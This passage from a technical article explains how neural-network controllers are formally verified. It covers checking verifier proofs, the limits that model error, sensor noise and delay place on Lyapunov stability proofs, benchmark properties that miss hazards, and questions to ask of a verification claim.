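action = ReLU(p + v) + p ≤ (p + v)/2 + 1 + p.

The checker then does the following:

1. It confirms that the two parts cover the whole square.
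2. It confirms that z/2 + 1 is above ReLU(z) from z = −2 to z = 2. The ReLU's graph bends upwards, so comparing the end points is enough.
3. It adds up the coefficients and evaluates the result at the worst corner, p = v = 1, which gives 3.

It repeats the last two steps for the other part, using exact fractions throughout. The checker doesn't need the attack, the search for good slopes or the rule for choosing splits, which make up much of a verifier's code. It would have caught the pooling bug if its own definition of pooling was right.

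This takes a long time on hard problems because there are so many parts. In the 22-hour planar quadrotor run, α,β-CROWN examined 1.1 billion parts. About half of these would be final parts that need a check, so a program that checked 1,000 per second would take more than six days. Sines don't have exact fractional values, so the checker would also need proven limits for them. Cutting planes are also hard to check, because a commercial solver usually doesn't output how it derived them.

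*SoundnessBench* notes that existing methods for producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't test others. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, a less demanding option is to save the list of final parts and bound each one again in 64-bit arithmetic, preferably with a different library.

### A correct proof about the wrong machine

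A checked proof about the cart still assumes that the motor accelerates it exactly as the model predicts. Let the true law be v′ = −θ × action, where θ is 1 in the model and smaller for a heavier cart. For the imitator that equals the expert's law, the Lyapunov function V = 7p² + 2pv + 3v² then changes at the rate

V′ = −4θp² + 14(1 − θ)pv − (6θ − 2)v².

This is negative everywhere except at the centre when θ is between 0.67 and 2.93. The same V therefore proves stability for any mass from 0.35 to 1.49 times the assumed mass. For a cart twice as heavy, V rises at p = v = 1, so the proof fails even though the cart would still settle.

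To prove this with a verifier, the engineer makes θ a third input with its own range, which enlarges the search. If the verifier has to split θ into 32 intervals, as it does p and v, it needs 32 times as many boxes.

The verifier can account for an unknown push w, such as wind, without an extra input. If v′ = −action + w and w is at most w̄ in size, the push increases V′ by at most w̄|2p + 6v|. The absolute value equals ReLU(2p + 6v) + ReLU(−2p − 6v), so the verifier can include this worst case directly in the graph. Near the centre, however, this term is larger than the rate at which V decreases without the push. The proof then shows only that the cart ends up in a region around the centre, whose size grows with w̄.

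For a model with discrete steps, the engineer can use a bound e on the distance between the predicted next state x⁺ and the true one. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the condition becomes

V(x⁺) + L·e ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

and x⁺ must also stay at least e away from the edge of the box. The condition can't hold where V(x) is less than L·e, so a larger model error again means a larger region around the target without a proof.

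The value of e depends on what the model is compared with. If a small network has replaced known equations, as in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a verifier can bound the difference between the two. The difference between the equations and the real machine can only be measured, which gives statistical confidence rather than a proof for every state.

### States, sensors and delays outside the proof

A proof about the network alone also holds only inside its box. The cart's original imitator stays within the limit of 3.5 throughout the square, but at p = v = 1.2, outside it, the imitator commands 3.6. The introductory example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks only that V decreases over a box, so a "verified" result there doesn't guarantee that every trajectory starting in the box reaches the target.

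Sensor errors are easy to include in a proof about the network alone. If each reading may be off by 0.1, the engineer enlarges the square so that each reading ranges from −1.1 to 1.1. The original imitator's command is then at most 3.3, still within the limit. In a closed-loop proof, the plant moves according to the true state but the network reacts to the measured one, so the two sensor errors become additional inputs. Dividing each error's range into 32 intervals multiplies the number of boxes by about 1,000.

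Delay can make a stable controller unstable. If the expert's command 2p + v reaches the motor more than about 0.42 time units late, the cart oscillates with growing amplitude. An imitator that matches the expert perfectly does the same, even though the Lyapunov proof, which assumes no delay, is still correct. To include a delay of k steps, the engineer adds the last k commands to the state. With four steps of delay, the cart's state grows from two variables to six, and the uniform grid from 1,024 boxes to about a billion.

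### Properties that leave out the hazard

A reasonable property can still permit a failure, as some competition benchmarks show. For an object detector, the property holds if, under every allowed change to the image, at least one predicted box locates the original object. A detector that also reported nonexistent objects could pass.

In another benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property compares the requested distance with the estimate. If the second network misjudges the picture, the property can hold even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance, or fail even though the picture is accurate.

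Sometimes the verified network isn't the one in use. A database system may use several small networks, with the first one choosing which of the others to run. Verifiers had trouble with this structure, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to do the same job. A proof about that network doesn't cover the original ones, just as a proof about an expert doesn't cover a network trained to imitate it.

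### What to ask of a verification claim

For a controller, the useful questions are specific:

- What is the exact property? "Safe" could mean that a command stays within the motor's limit or that two aircraft never collide.
- Which states does it cover, and is there a proof that the machine stays among them?
- Which plant model did the verifier use, and how much model error, sensor error and delay does the proof allow?
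- In what arithmetic did the verifier run, and in what arithmetic does the controller run? If these differ, the property needs a margin larger than the possible rounding error.
- Which version of the tool produced the result? A proof about average pooling from before the auto_LiRPA fix needs to be repeated. The α,β-CROWN team also asks users to treat its competition code as a way to reproduce the results and to use the main version for everything else, so the competition record belongs to slightly different software. For NeuralSAT, the 2026 report and the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues list the same code version, although the competitions were a year apart.
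- How many cases timed out? For an image classifier, each timeout leaves one image undecided. In a stability proof, one undecided box can invalidate the conclusion for every trajectory that passes through it, so 99.9% of boxes verified is not a 99.9% guarantee. The engineer has to finish the remaining boxes or find a smaller region that the machine never leaves and that contains none of them.
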